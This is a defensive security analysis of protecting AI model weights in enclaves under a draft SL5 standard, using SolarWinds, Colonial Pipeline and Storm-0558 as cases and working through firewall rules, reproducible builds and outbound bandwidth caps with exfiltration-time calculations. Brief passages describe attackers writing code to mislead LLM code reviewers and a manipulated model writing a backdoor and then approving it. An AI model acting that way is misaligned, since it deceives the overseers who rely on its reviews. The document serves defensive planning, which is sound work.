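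### Senator Wyden's question about outgoing connections

SUNBURST was of little use to its operators unless it could contact them. In February 2021 Senator Ron Wyden asked CISA whether victims could have neutralised it by putting firewalls in front of their Orion servers and blocking outgoing connections to the internet. SolarWinds' chief executive had told Wyden's office that Orion servers had no need to contact unknown servers, and that even connections to SolarWinds itself provided only limited functions.

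CISA (2021) replied on 3 June that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections "would have neutralized the malware". The agency had seen networks where such a firewall stopped the connection attempts and no further exploitation followed. SolarWinds' analysis supports this by listing customers whose Orion server had no internet access among those SUNBURST could not have affected.

CISA also objected that the measure would not work against all types of intrusion and that some agencies' operations might not allow it. It agreed with official guidance that firewalls should block all traffic except what an organisation needs, but thought it impractical to order specific settings across agencies with such different requirements. CISA had long recommended that agencies segment their internal networks, but when Wyden asked how many had done so, it had no data.

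Security experts told SC Magazine that blocking outgoing traffic alone would not have protected organisations from infiltration. This is compatible with CISA's answer, because the firewall would have disabled one backdoor but an attacker could still have entered with a guessed password. The SolarWinds attackers might also have designed their malware differently if most customers had blocked unknown addresses. For example, they might have tried to send commands through SolarWinds' own servers, which some firewalls would have allowed.

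Still, this is better evidence for a boundary rule than the Target or Maersk cases, because some networks had the rule and the backdoor failed there. The rule also suits a weight enclave unusually well, because a monitoring server inside one should have no legitimate reason to contact the internet, while a government department may have hundreds of servers that do. The rule has to cover indirect routes, including the service that looks up internet addresses, because SUNBURST received its first instructions through such lookups.

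The rule would not stop a wiper, which needs no outbound connection. Capping the volume of outgoing data would have been a poor substitute for blocking it completely, because commands and replies can be very small.

CISA's EINSTEIN system, which examined traffic at the edges of federal networks, missed the backdoor because it looked largely for known signs of attack, and defenders did not yet know the signs of this one. CISA knew of no government agency or private company whose tools for spotting unusual network behaviour would have detected or prevented the intrusions. Detection is easier in an enclave whose servers should never contact the internet, because a single attempt to do so is a reason to investigate, however normal the traffic looks.

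### Signed and allowed code in a weight enclave

A valid signature proves where a file came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless. The SolarWinds attackers put their code into a file that the company was about to sign, so they did not need to steal its signing key. If a signing service accepts whatever the build server sends, an intruder on that server can do much of what they could do with the key itself.

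Signatures are still useful because they stop an intruder from replacing an update on a download server or altering a program already in storage. Attackers must instead compromise the software's maker, which is harder. The SolarWinds attackers spent more than a year inside the company before their backdoor reached a customer.

The draft SL5 standard requires code in a weight enclave to be tested and on a list of allowed software, as well as signed. Thiergart and colleagues extend the signature check to the AI chips, which must refuse to run any unsigned part of a calculation even if an intruder controls the server around them.

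How much a list of approved software helps depends on what each entry permits. NIST's catalogue lets a company approve either specific versions of a program or anything from a specific source. If the entry for Orion had allowed any software signed by SolarWinds, the malicious update would have run immediately. An entry with the exact hash of one version would have blocked the update until someone approved it, but that person would have needed a way to detect that it was malicious.

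A short test in an obvious laboratory might have missed SUNBURST, because the malware stopped when it detected an analysis environment and left unpredictable delays between its connection attempts. A better test would run the update for several weeks on a machine that looks like a working part of the enclave and record every connection the update attempts. An attacker can still evade this test by making the code wait longer than the test lasts.

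The draft's screening of incoming material would have had a similar problem. Automated tools in the staging area examine all outside data, including code and configuration files. Material that fails is quarantined, and people review some or all of it before deciding whether to release it. The company also records which version of the detection software examined each item, so that it can rescan old material when the software improves. But while the Orion intrusions were under way, defenders had no known network sign to look for. Thiergart and colleagues add the newer problem that attackers may write code that misleads the language models a company uses to review it.

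The list may be most valuable because it requires somebody to justify each program. The draft would limit enclaves to the minimum of necessary software, and a broad management product like Orion would be hard to justify under that rule. Orion is useful largely because it monitors the whole network at once, which also makes it dangerous. An enclave could instead have a small program on each machine that sends temperatures, error counts and similar readings to a monitoring server. That server would need no account on the machines it monitors, so an intruder who took it over could not use it to log in to them.

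CISA's cleanup instructions define the affected network as all machines that share "a logical trust or any account credentials" with Orion, regardless of physical layout. This is a good test of how far a management system reaches. By that definition, a monitoring server in the office is part of the enclave's boundary if it holds even one password that works inside. The agency told owners to block traffic between Orion and anything outside the network used to manage devices, and to keep cloud accounts out of on-premises Orion installations.

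Firmware for AI chips is a harder case because the company cannot do without it. The draft requires chips to accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, and warns that anyone who can modify the firmware can disable memory isolation and encryption. The signing requirement stops an intruder at the AI company from installing altered firmware, but it makes the chip maker's build server as attractive a target as SolarWinds' was. The draft also calls for companies to test a sample of chips before accepting them, partly to confirm that they reject unsigned firmware. This test would not reveal a backdoor in firmware that the manufacturer had unknowingly signed.

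### Rebuilding software as a check on the build server

Independent rebuilding means compiling the same source code a second time on separate machines and comparing the hashes of the two resulting files. To alter the program unnoticed, an intruder has to make the same change on both sets of machines. In the SolarWinds attack, the repository was clean, so a second build server without SUNSPOT would have produced a clean program, and the comparison would have shown a difference.

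SolarWinds adopted a version of this afterwards. It now builds its software in three separate environments, with changing build systems and different user credentials, and compares the results. The separate credentials matter as much as the separate machines, because an intruder who gained an administrator account shared by all three environments could infect them all.

Two builds of the same source code often differ even when nobody has tampered with them. A compiler may record the time of day or the name of a folder in the finished file, or process files in a different order when several processors share the work. Engineers have to remove these variations before a difference can indicate tampering. A process that gives identical results every time is called a reproducible build. In the Rust Foundation's *SLSA++ A Survey of Software Supply Chain Security Practices and Beliefs*, respondents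 considered a central build service relatively easy to adopt and reproducible builds substantially harder.

Rebuilding also leaves some attacks untouched:

- If the attackers change the repository itself, every build contains their change. Code review is the defence here.
- If all the environments use the same infected compiler or outside library, the results will match and all be bad.
- If a customer does not have the source code, it cannot rebuild the product and has to rely on the maker or on an outside firm to do so.

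When companies develop critical components themselves because the supply-chain risk is unacceptable, Thiergart and colleagues tell them in their draft to keep the source code, build scripts and tests. A second team would need the same materials to repeat a build, but the draft does not require independent rebuilding. Official guidance from the Enduring Security Framework, a US public-private partnership, goes further by recommending reproducible builds together with analysis of the finished program, according to the software security company ReversingLabs.

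A later version of the SL5 standard should probably include building the programs that handle unencrypted weights on two separate servers and comparing the results. An AI company has the source code for many of these programs because it writes them itself, and an enclave with little software has fewer programs to rebuild. The two build servers should have different administrators, and neither server should be able to sign anything. A separate signing machine would receive both results and sign only if they match. An intruder would then have to take over both build servers, the signing machine, or the review process for code entering the repository.

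Before buying a closed product, the company could ask the maker for evidence of independent builds. Large buyers of AI chips may have enough influence to get this evidence for firmware. Smaller companies probably do not, and would have to rely more on keeping the product away from the weights.

### Research code that changes every day

These checks suit software that changes a few times a year, but AI research code can change several times an hour. Suppose 40 researchers each make ten changes a day to programs that use protected weights, and a reviewer needs 15 minutes to check each change. The reviews would take 100 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 12 people.

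Many of those changes may not need new code. A researcher who wants to try a different learning rate, which controls how strongly each training step adjusts the weights, can change a number in a settings file. If nine in ten changes are of this kind, software can check them automatically, and the remaining 40 take ten hours to review. The settings must have a fixed format with narrow limits, because a file that can name any program to run, or any place to save the weights, is effectively code.

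A company could match its checks to how often each kind of software changes:

| Software in the enclave | Typical time between changes | Checks before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip firmware and drivers | Months | Maker's signature; long test on spare machines |
| Operating system, compilers and libraries | Weeks | Approval of exact versions; independent rebuilding where source code is available |
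| Training and inference programs | Days | Review by a second person; automated tests; two matching builds |
| Experiment settings | Minutes or hours | Automatic check against fixed limits |

Libraries need particular attention because they contain most of the code that runs. A researcher's 300-line program may load dozens of public packages, which load others in turn. If someone steals the account of a volunteer who maintains one of these packages and publishes a new version with a backdoor, a build server that always fetches the latest version will include the backdoor the same day. Rebuilding the software independently on a second server would not reveal the backdoor if both servers fetched the same package.

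A company can avoid adopting new versions automatically by keeping its own copies of approved packages and building only from those. It can also wait a few weeks before adopting a new version, in the hope that someone else finds any problems first. A few weeks would have been too short in the SolarWinds case, where customers had the backdoor for about nine months before anyone disclosed it. Waiting also leaves flaws unfixed that attackers may already be exploiting. CISA recommended that customers who rebuilt their Orion systems after the attack install updates within 48 hours of release.

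How long to delay an update depends on what can reach the program. Software that accepts requests from outside the enclave needs security fixes quickly. Updates to a charting library that never handles outside data can wait, or the company can remove the library and draw the charts elsewhere.

The draft SL5 standard keeps the fastest-changing code out of the enclave, on the wider air-gapped network. This protects the weights only if code is not trusted just because it worked there. Successful experiments on that network will often become part of the next training program, and researchers will want to move them quickly. They should arrive at the enclave as source code for review and a fresh build, because a program built on the less protected network may contain code that is absent from its source.

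AI models will increase the amount of code waiting for that review. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the non-profit that hosts the SL5 Task Force says that, on the current path, AI will likely automate much of AI research before companies reach SL5. Models could help review code as well as write it, but if a company uses the same model for both, a manipulated model could write a backdoor and then approve it. Using a different model as reviewer would reduce this risk, but people would still need to read the small part of the code that can open the weight files or send data out.

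## Dependence on outside systems and the Colonial Pipeline shutdown

A protected segment that depends on something outside its boundary can stop operating even if no attacker enters it. Sometimes a login server or billing system it relies on has failed. At other times everything inside still works, but its operators are afraid to keep it running because nobody can show that it is clean.

Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from refineries on the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor, and supplies nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021, hackers attacked the company's business network with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money for the key. The company then shut down the pipeline itself, although popular accounts say the hackers did. The public record does not show that the attackers reached the operational technology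 (OT) that controls the pipeline.

### From the ransom note to the restart

The attackers entered on 29 April 2021, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), which relies on public reports. They used an old remote-access account that required only a password. The laboratory, citing a news report of 4 June, traces the password to a collection of leaked ones. On 8 June, Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told senators that investigators were still trying to find out how the attackers had got the password. The attackers copied about 100 GB of company data before they started the encryption.

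Blount's written statement to Congress, *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), gives the timeline of the shutdown. Just before 5 a.m. on Friday 7 May, an employee found the ransom note on a computer in the business network and told the operations supervisor in the control centre, who ordered a halt. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped. Everyone at Colonial may stop work if they believe the safety of its systems is at risk, so the supervisor did not need an executive's approval.

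Blount decided that evening to negotiate, and the company paid 75 bitcoin, then worth $4.4 million, the next day. The Justice Department later recovered 63.7 of them, or 85 percent. The price of bitcoin had fallen, so the recovered coins were worth only $2.3 million, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown* (2021).

According to Government Technology, an executive of the security firm Mandiant told lawmakers that the payment turned out to be unnecessary because Colonial could restore its systems from backups. But on 7 May, Colonial expected to need several days just to find out whether the backups were usable.

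The restart began at about 5 p.m. on 12 May. Deliveries had resumed in every market by the next afternoon, and volumes were back to normal on 17 May, according to Colonial Pipeline's *Media Statement Update*. One senator said nearly 16,000 filling stations ran out of fuel, partly because of panic buying.

### Evidence about the control network

CISA and the FBI announced on 11 May that they had seen no sign of the attackers moving into the operational network. Four weeks later, Blount testified in *Senate Hearing 117-429* that Mandiant had "not confirmed any evidence" of attackers in the OT system and was still investigating. Idaho National Laboratory went further in 2022 and described the OT segments as "left intact and operational", but noted that nobody had released a technical report on the attack.

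A lack of evidence that attackers reached a network means less when the company could not look closely. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, argued in July 2021 that pipeline and power companies were often in this position. In *Countering Ransomware in Critical Infrastructure*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee, Lee (2021) described responding to cases linked to SolarWinds in which companies lacked the data to tell whether attackers had compromised their operational technology (OT). He added that companies with ransomware in their OT tended to think they were better off than they were. Lee had an interest in the argument because he sells OT monitoring and Colonial had recently hired him. He did not claim that Colonial's own control network had been compromised.

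According to the laboratory's study, the ransomware encrypted servers that were connected to the control system and stored important information about the pipeline's operation. If so, the attackers damaged servers right at the boundary of the control system, and the operators may have lost data they needed. But the claim needs better support, because the laboratory's source is a security vendor's blog post from 11 May 2021, four days after the attack, when few outsiders could have known this.

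### Fear of spread or loss of billing

Blount described the shutdown as a precaution. He testified that the supervisor wanted to keep the malware from spreading to the OT network "if it had not already". When asked at the Senate hearing whether the attack would have reached OT if the pipeline had kept running, he replied that a one percent chance of compromise was enough to justify the shutdown. He also said the company probably did not know for days whether the attackers were in the control system.

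The fear was reasonable. A year earlier, ransomware had struck the business network of an American natural gas facility and then its operational network, according to Zero Day's *Ransomware Infection on Colonial Pipeline Shows Potential for Worse Gas Disruption*. Colonial's two networks also had a connection that an intruder might have used. An unnamed source at another oil company told Zero Day that a computer on the control network recorded how much fuel each customer received and sent the figures through a firewall to the business network. Most traffic flowed in that direction, but the source believed nothing prevented it from flowing the other way.

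The second explanation also involves that connection, because a ticketing system on the business network used the fuel figures to prepare invoices. KVIA's *Colonial Pipeline reportedly did pay ransom to cyber hackers* carries a CNN story in which three people briefed on the matter said Colonial stopped the pipeline because the attack had compromised its billing system and it feared it could not work out what to charge. Another source told CNN that billing was central to the pipeline's operation. When CNN asked about this, a spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied it, and repeated that the company had taken systems offline to contain the threat.

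Other business systems besides billing were involved. The shutdown also affected the system shippers use to book space for their fuel, according to Argus Media's *Ransomware halts Colonial Pipeline operations*. Blount told the U.S. Senate committee that Colonial spent the first week restoring the "critical systems that we needed on the IT side" to bring the pipeline back safely. He did not name them, but his answer makes it hard to argue that the pipeline could have run normally without the business network.

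Two later events suggest that the dependence was only partial. Colonial was still bringing seven finance systems back online in the week of 7 June, more than three weeks after fuel began to flow again. S&P Global's *Colonial Pipeline's customer communications system back online after experiencing problems* (2021) reports that the shippers' booking system failed for most of the day on 18 May while the pipeline kept running. Neither event is conclusive, because billing may not have been among the seven systems, and a pipeline can run on existing bookings more easily for a day than for a week.

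Fear that the attack would spread is the more plausible motive for the decision to shut down the pipeline. A control-room supervisor gave the order within about an hour of the discovery of the ransom note, when nobody knew how far the attack had spread. However, the main witness to this motive is the chief executive, who had good reason to prefer an explanation based on safety to one based on billing. The loss of business systems better explains why the pipeline stayed off for five days.

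Colonial Pipeline's first statements allow a third reading, in which the company disconnected some systems as a precaution and the pipeline may have stopped because it depended on them. In those statements, the company attributed the halt to taking "certain systems offline", whereas Blount later described a deliberate order to stop the pipeline.

### Five days without a manual alternative

Operators ran some of the pipeline by hand. By the afternoon of 11 May, Colonial had delivered about 41 million gallons since the shutdown, roughly a tenth of what it would usually have moved in that time at its normal rate of about 100 million gallons a day. Blount told senators that his team had considered running the whole system manually but concluded that repairing the critical IT systems would be quicker. Many of the people who had once operated pipelines by hand had retired.

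The federal pipeline safety regulator thought poor preparation had made the outage worse. In May 2022 it proposed a penalty of $986,400 for alleged violations in Colonial's control-room procedures (Luczak, *PHMSA Issues $1MM Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline*). The regulator alleged that Colonial had never tested its communication plan for manual operation at six locations between Louisiana and New Jersey, according to the law firm Vinson & Elkins in *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*. These were allegations, but the Ukrainian distributors, whose staff were used to manual work, recovered quickly, which offers some support for the regulator's reasoning.

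Colonial also had to rule out a physical attack, because on the first morning it could not have known whether the pipeline was damaged. Staff drove more than 29,000 miles along the route and read pressure gauges by hand while, in Blount's words, "our OT was not visible". They kept the line under pressure so it could restart faster. The inspections found no damage.

### Other stops that victims chose

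The natural gas facility attacked before Colonial never lost control of its operations, though it could not monitor some of its systems. It still shut down its pipeline for two days and had no specific plan for a cyberattack, according to Fortune (2021). The shutdown was shorter than Colonial's, which lasted five days, although the ransomware did reach operational systems at this facility.

M&S also chose to shut down many of its own systems in April 2025, and its estimate of £300 million in lost profit covers both the intrusion and the response. Nobody has published an estimate of what either M&S or Colonial would have lost by leaving more systems running. A company can see the losses from a shutdown within days but can only guess at the harm it prevented.

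### What US pipeline rules require

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees pipeline security as well as airport checks. According to a Federal Register notice, it issued its first detailed security measures for pipelines on 19 July 2021, about ten weeks after the shutdown, and has renewed them since.

In July 2022, TSA revised its rules to require results instead of prescribing methods. Companies must separate their networks so that OT can keep operating safely if an attacker compromises IT (TSA, 2022). This is stricter than requiring them to keep intruders out of OT, which Colonial may have done in May 2021 even though its pipeline stopped. To comply, a company has to know which business systems its pipeline needs and have some way of working without them.

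Version 02F of the directive took effect on 3 May 2025. It requires operators of critical pipelines that TSA had notified before 26 July 2022 to identify their critical systems, segment their networks, control access and monitor continuously, according to Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025). The directives are temporary. The previous version, TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024), was to last one year from 27 July 2024. If 02F had the same term, it expired in May 2026 unless TSA renewed it, so operators need to check for a successor before relying on its text. In 2022, TSA announced that it would begin formal rulemaking, the process US agencies use to make lasting regulations.

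### What a weight enclave needs from outside

A weight enclave in a connected company could shut down for either of the reasons Colonial did. Practical dependence is easier to examine in advance, because the company can list what crosses the boundary and ask what would happen without it. The table covers the case where each service runs on the office side.

| Service outside the enclave | If it fails, training | If it fails, serving customers |
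|---|---|---|
| Login checks | Continues until a job has to renew its access | Continues, but staff cannot log in to fix faults |
| Job scheduling | Continues until a machine breaks and needs replacing | Continues at its current capacity |
| Software packages | Continues until a restarted machine tries to download one | Same |
| Monitoring | Continues, but staff cannot see faults or intruders | Same |
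| Customer traffic | Continues | Stops immediately |
| Usage records and billing | Continues | Continues unpaid, unless the company stops it |

Only one of these failures stops anything immediately, and the others are easy to overlook because they cause trouble hours or days later. Suppose a training run uses 300 servers, and on average one fails every two days. If the scheduler is on the office network and ransomware encrypts it, the run will probably continue through the first day. When a server then fails, nothing assigns a replacement, and the run stops even though no attacker has reached the enclave.

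Most of these services can move inside the enclave, which can have its own scheduler, directory and local store of approved packages. Monitoring can also run inside and send copies of its readings out. Each service moved inside adds code that somebody must review.

Customer traffic must still cross the enclave's boundary, because the customers are outside it. For billing, the enclave could count each customer's tokens and store the totals until the office systems are working again. The company would send its invoices late, but it would not have to shut the service down or provide it for free.

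A paper inventory will miss some of the enclave's dependencies on outside systems. Programs may contact an outside clock, look up internet addresses through an office server, or check a licence once a week. The only reliable way to find these dependencies is to disconnect the enclave and see what stops working. A one-hour test would miss the weekly licence check, so at least one test should last longer than a week, perhaps on a small copy of the enclave with a less valuable model.

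### Showing within hours that an enclave is clean

Colonial's supervisor could not have proved at 5:30 a.m. that the control network was clean, so shutting down the pipeline was sensible. An AI company that finds ransomware in its office network will be in the same position unless it has arranged beforehand to have evidence that the enclave holding its model weights is clean. Without that evidence, doubt alone may lead the company to shut the enclave down, even if the attackers never targeted it.

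Nobody can prove that an intruder was never there, but a company can show that certain records would contain traces of an intrusion, that the intruder could not have changed those records, and that they contain no such traces. This is much stronger evidence than simply having found nothing. The records must be out of reach of both office and enclave accounts, for example in a store that receives them through a one-way data diode and does not allow deletion.

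With such a store, the checks could run in this order:

1. Security staff compare every connection across the boundary with the list of permitted ones, and look for a matching job or repair ticket.
2. Each machine sends a signed hash of the software it loaded at startup, produced by a security chip on the machine. Staff compare it with the approved list.
3. Someone compares the enclave's accounts and administrator groups with a printed list.
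4. Every person with an enclave account confirms which of the recent sessions were theirs.
5. A program calculates the hashes of the weight files and compares them with earlier ones. At two gigabytes a second, a terabyte takes a little over eight minutes.

Each check has limits. Hashes of the weight files reveal changes but not copying. Hashes taken at startup miss malware that entered a running machine's memory later. The fourth check may be the best way to catch a stolen session, which looks like ordinary work in every other record. But people forget what they did even a few days earlier, and an intruder may have acted through a session that its owner remembers opening.

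The records also have to reach back far enough. Colonial's attackers had been inside for eight days, but those at SolarWinds had been inside for more than a year. Staff can't review a year of connections in one morning, but if they run the same checks every night, they only have to review activity since the last clean result, plus anything the new attack gives them reason to recheck. Lee's testimony suggests that this kind of monitoring may be unusual. He estimated that in early 2021 monitoring covered less than 5 percent of the US electricity system's OT. By July it covered more than 70 percent, after the government had asked for better monitoring and the industry had chosen his company's product.

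An outside firm should repeat some of the checks, since customers and governments may not trust a company's report on its own enclave. The firm needs a contract, cleared staff and working accounts before an attack, because negotiating access once one has begun will delay its findings by days.

### Cutting links while customers wait

Stopping a pipeline also prevents anyone from misusing it, whereas a company can cut an enclave's links without switching the enclave off. If no data can leave, a thief inside cannot send the weights out over the network, and a training run that already has everything it needs can continue. The company can therefore cut the links at the first serious alarm without interrupting such a run.

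Serving is harder, since every answer to a customer has to cross the boundary. The company could close the links in stages, starting with administrators' sessions, job submissions and file transfers, because these offer an intruder the most and customers would not notice their loss for hours. The narrow interface that carries questions and answers would stay open, with a lower cap on its traffic, until the company completes its checks or finds something suspicious inside. This works only if the interface runs on separate machines with separate accounts. If customers' requests pass through a server that office administrators also use, the company cannot cut off the administrators without cutting off customers too.

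How long a company should halt service depends on how likely it is that a theft is under way. Suppose a halt costs $20 million a day and the company estimates that it would lose $5 billion if its weights were stolen. A one percent chance of theft is then an expected loss of $50 million, which justifies a halt of up to two and a half days if the halt would certainly prevent the theft. If the first checks reduce the chance to 0.1 percent, the expected loss falls to $5 million, which justifies up to six hours. In practice the probabilities would be rough guesses. The calculation also leaves out the harm to everyone else if a dangerous model is stolen, which is a reason to halt service for longer than the company's own losses would justify.

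Cutting the links has risks, because it alerts the intruders and staff can no longer watch what they do. It also doesn't stop malware that is already inside and needs no further commands, like the program used in Kyiv in 2016, so an isolated enclave could continue training for a day and then lose its checkpoints to a wiper. The company should have a recent offline copy of the checkpoints before it lets an isolated run continue.

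Colonial's rule that any employee may stop work is worth applying to the links. An engineer on the night shift should be able to cut them without calling anyone first, and without fear of punishment if the alarm proves false. Reopening them should require two people and the results of the checks. The rule is practical only if a false alarm causes little disruption. If each one takes the service offline for five days, managers will start asking engineers to call them before cutting the links.

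## Limits on data leaving a protected segment

A thief who has reached a leading model's weights still has to get a terabyte or more of data out. Sabotage, as in Ukraine and at Maersk, doesn't require this. RAND expected models to keep growing and thought their size would make theft easier to notice or prevent.

An outbound limit caps how much data can leave a segment in a given time, whatever the data is and whoever sends it, which makes the size of the weights a defence. Monitoring, by contrast, stops a theft only if software or staff recognise it and then act, which Target's security team failed to do. On some Orion servers, a firewall rule that blocked all outgoing connections disabled the backdoor. A weight enclave needs a looser limit because it has to send out at least the results of its work.

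*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, however they got in.

### The cap in the draft SL5 standard

The draft SL5 standard limits outbound data through control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", which comes from NIST's catalogue. NIST suggests many techniques for this control, such as looking for unusual volumes of traffic or for data hidden inside other data, but most of them work only if they detect an attempt. Thiergart and colleagues keep several of these as additional measures and put a hardware cap on the enclave's outbound flow, which is meant to hold "even if attempts go undetected".

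The cap has to be in hardware because an intruder with administrator rights on a firewall can remove a limit set in its software. Intruders gained such rights at the Polish wind and solar farms. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes outgoing cables that physically cannot carry data quickly, and several independent devices that each count the data leaving, so that an intruder would have to defeat all of them.

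As the draft states, the control depends on the protected models being much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where they are not, the draft requires "alternative controls" but does not name any. It also gives no figure for the cap, so each company has to choose one based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

NIST's text also requires exfiltration tests, but the draft doesn't specify how often to run them. A company could fill a file the size of the weights with random numbers, place it in the enclave, and ask testers to get it out. They should try every exit, including the links for backups, monitoring and hardware management, because the limits add up. Ten exits capped at 1 Mbit/s each together allow 10 Mbit/s, and an attacker who finds a forgotten exit without a cap can avoid the capped ones entirely.

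At least one developer has started to use such limits. In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold its weights. Security systems can block traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use, and a lower limit gives them more time to detect it. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make it very difficult for a thief to finish before being detected, which implies that they were not yet that low. The draft standard is stricter, since its cap has to work even if nobody detects the theft.

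### How long a theft would take

A model with one trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 trillion bits, or 2 TB. A thief could send it over a link that carries one billion bits a second (1 Gbit/s) in 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The table repeats the calculation for slower links and for a model a tenth of the size.

| Outbound rate | 2 TB model | 200 GB model |
|---|---|---|
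| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 32 Mbit/s | 6 days | 14 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 19 days |
| 100 kbit/s | 5 years | 6 months |
| 73 kbit/s, the average at Target | 7 years | 8 months |

The last row averages the 11 GB stolen from Target over two weeks. The thieves did not need to move data faster, because card numbers take up little space.

Smaller or compressed models take proportionally less time to copy out. A company should therefore set its cap on outbound data according to the smallest version of the model still worth stealing, which may be much smaller than the file on its disks.

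The longer an intruder can stay, the lower the cap on outbound data must be. At 1 Mbit/s, the attackers in Ukraine and at SolarWinds would both have had time to send 2 TB. At 100 kbit/s, the transfer would take five years, and the model would probably be out of date by then.

These times are for a thief who has the whole link. In practice, legitimate traffic needs part of it, and a thief who can use only a tenth of the capacity needs ten times as long. Redwood Research regards having to share the link as a substantial obstacle even where the cap is too high to prevent a theft, because someone who takes over most of the outgoing traffic for weeks will probably disrupt the service or make its answers noticeably worse. But this helps only if somebody notices, so a company should not count on it when choosing the cap.

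A thief who copies a model slowly also needs all the pieces to come from the same version, and the weights change from week to week during training. Redwood Research suggests creating a similar problem for finished models. Many parts of a model can change places without affecting its answers, so the company could rearrange them periodically. A thief would then have to work out how the new pieces fit the old ones, or send more data.

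### Serving the public through a narrow exit

A low cap is hardest to maintain when a company serves a model to the public. A service that sends out a million tokens a second, at 4 bytes each, needs 32 Mbit/s. The company cannot set the cap below that without turning customers away, and 32 Mbit/s is enough to carry 2 TB out of the segment in about six days. A million tokens a second is a realistic figure. Redwood Research cites a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, which comes to roughly 1.5 million tokens a second across all its models.

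Redwood Research was nevertheless fairly hopeful about upload limits for models served to the public. It argued that the text a developer's best model produces over its lifetime should not be much larger than the model itself, because a company expecting far more use would do better to spend more on training. In the online discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a reply to a sceptical commenter called this similarity in size "a core assumption" of the method.

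In an example from the post, compression determines whether a model's output is larger or smaller than the model itself. Suppose a future model takes up 100 TB and writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people. At 4 bytes per token, the books take up 3,200 TB, or 32 times the size of the model. At one bit per token they take up 100 TB, the same as the model, and at a tenth of a bit they take up 10 TB. In an experiment with small models, Redwood Research compressed text to less than one bit per token but thought reaching a tenth of a bit was unlikely without further measures.

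The compression uses a weaker model, whose theft the company could accept, with a copy on each side of the boundary. The copy outside predicts each next word of the answer, and the enclave sends only the information needed to correct the prediction. Rinberg and colleagues tested this on real chatbot conversations. Using versions of an open model that they had adapted to each topic, they reduced the text from about 15 bits per token to about 9 percent of that, or 1.4 bits. At that size, the service that sends a million tokens a second would need about 1.4 Mbit/s instead of 32, and a thief using the whole link would need about four and a half months to take 2 TB instead of six days.

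Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that compression works only if the two copies of the weaker model make exactly the same predictions. Small numerical differences between machines can break this match and garble the rest of an answer.

Rinberg and colleagues also tested a much narrower channel. A small model outside the segment answers the customer and can ask a stronger model inside ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits leave for each problem. On problems that the strong model could solve and the small one could not, the small model with this help succeeded in 23 to 72 percent of cases on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. Much of that improvement did not come from the strong model. In one school mathematics test, the small model solved 23 percent of these problems with the strong model's answers and 19 percent when it answered its own questions. The strong model could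 also see the correct solution when it replied, which would not be possible in a real service. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ten bits can replace a full answer.

When a cap on outgoing data has to stay high, other defences can support it. For example, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking outgoing traffic and allowing a message out only in reply to an incoming request.

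A cap on outbound data works least well for cheaper models, which are smaller and which companies use to produce far more text. A company that runs such a model and its most capable one behind a single exit has to set the cap high enough for the busier model. The strongest model should therefore have its own enclave and its own cap, even if this leaves some computing power idle.

A person at Redwood Research who disclaimed expertise in security guessed that there was about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break in physically, and about a 60 percent chance that the limits would be a useful line of defence. Both guesses depend on how much text companies generate, which outsiders mostly cannot see.

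### Research that stays inside

A cap works much better for internal research, because most of what a model writes during research does not need to leave the enclave. If a model there generates the same million tokens a second while planning and analysing experiments, but only one token in a thousand crosses the boundary, the outbound connection needs a capacity of 32 kbit/s. At that rate, sending 2 TB would take nearly 16 years.

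The draft by Thiergart and colleagues proposes several ways to reduce the data that leaves the enclave. Systems that exchange a lot of data with the model can move into the enclave, so their traffic stays inside. The enclave can remove intermediate reasoning from the model's replies, combine many results into a summary, or send only the figure a researcher needs. A very capable model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, which less capable models on the surrounding network would carry out.

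Each of these limits has a drawback. A researcher who receives only an average cannot see the odd result that would have explained a failure. Removing the intermediate reasoning also hides it from staff who check whether the model is behaving as intended. Redwood Research suggests storing everything inside the segment, having another AI system monitor it, and releasing a passage only when that system flags it for review. Reviewers could also read the material at a workstation inside the segment.

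The draft's assumption does not hold for training across several sites. Sites that train one model together usually have to exchange updates about as large as the model itself, and at 1 Mbit/s a single 2 TB update would take half a year. The draft forbids direct network links between enclaves, so these updates would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make such training infeasible. They mention a speculative alternative in which couriers would carry updates between sites once a day.

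People will also ask for exceptions to a tight cap, usually for good reasons. An engineer with a 500 GB file of diagnostic data would need 46 days to send it out at 1 Mbit/s, so they will ask to carry it out on a disk or to have the limit raised for an evening. If the limit is raised to 1 Gbit/s, an evening is long enough for an attacker to steal the weights. It is better to give the engineer somewhere to work inside the enclave.

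### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

Capping the volume of data that can leave a segment does not protect very small secrets. In July 2023, Microsoft disclosed that a hacking group it calls Storm-0558 had used forged login tokens to read customers' email. The group had obtained a signing key, which an identity system uses to prove that its tokens are genuine. The key belonged to Microsoft itself, whereas the SolarWinds attackers had forged tokens with keys belonging to individual victims. Such a key is usually no larger than a couple of kilobytes, so it could leave through a connection limited to 100 kbit/s in less than a fifth of a second.

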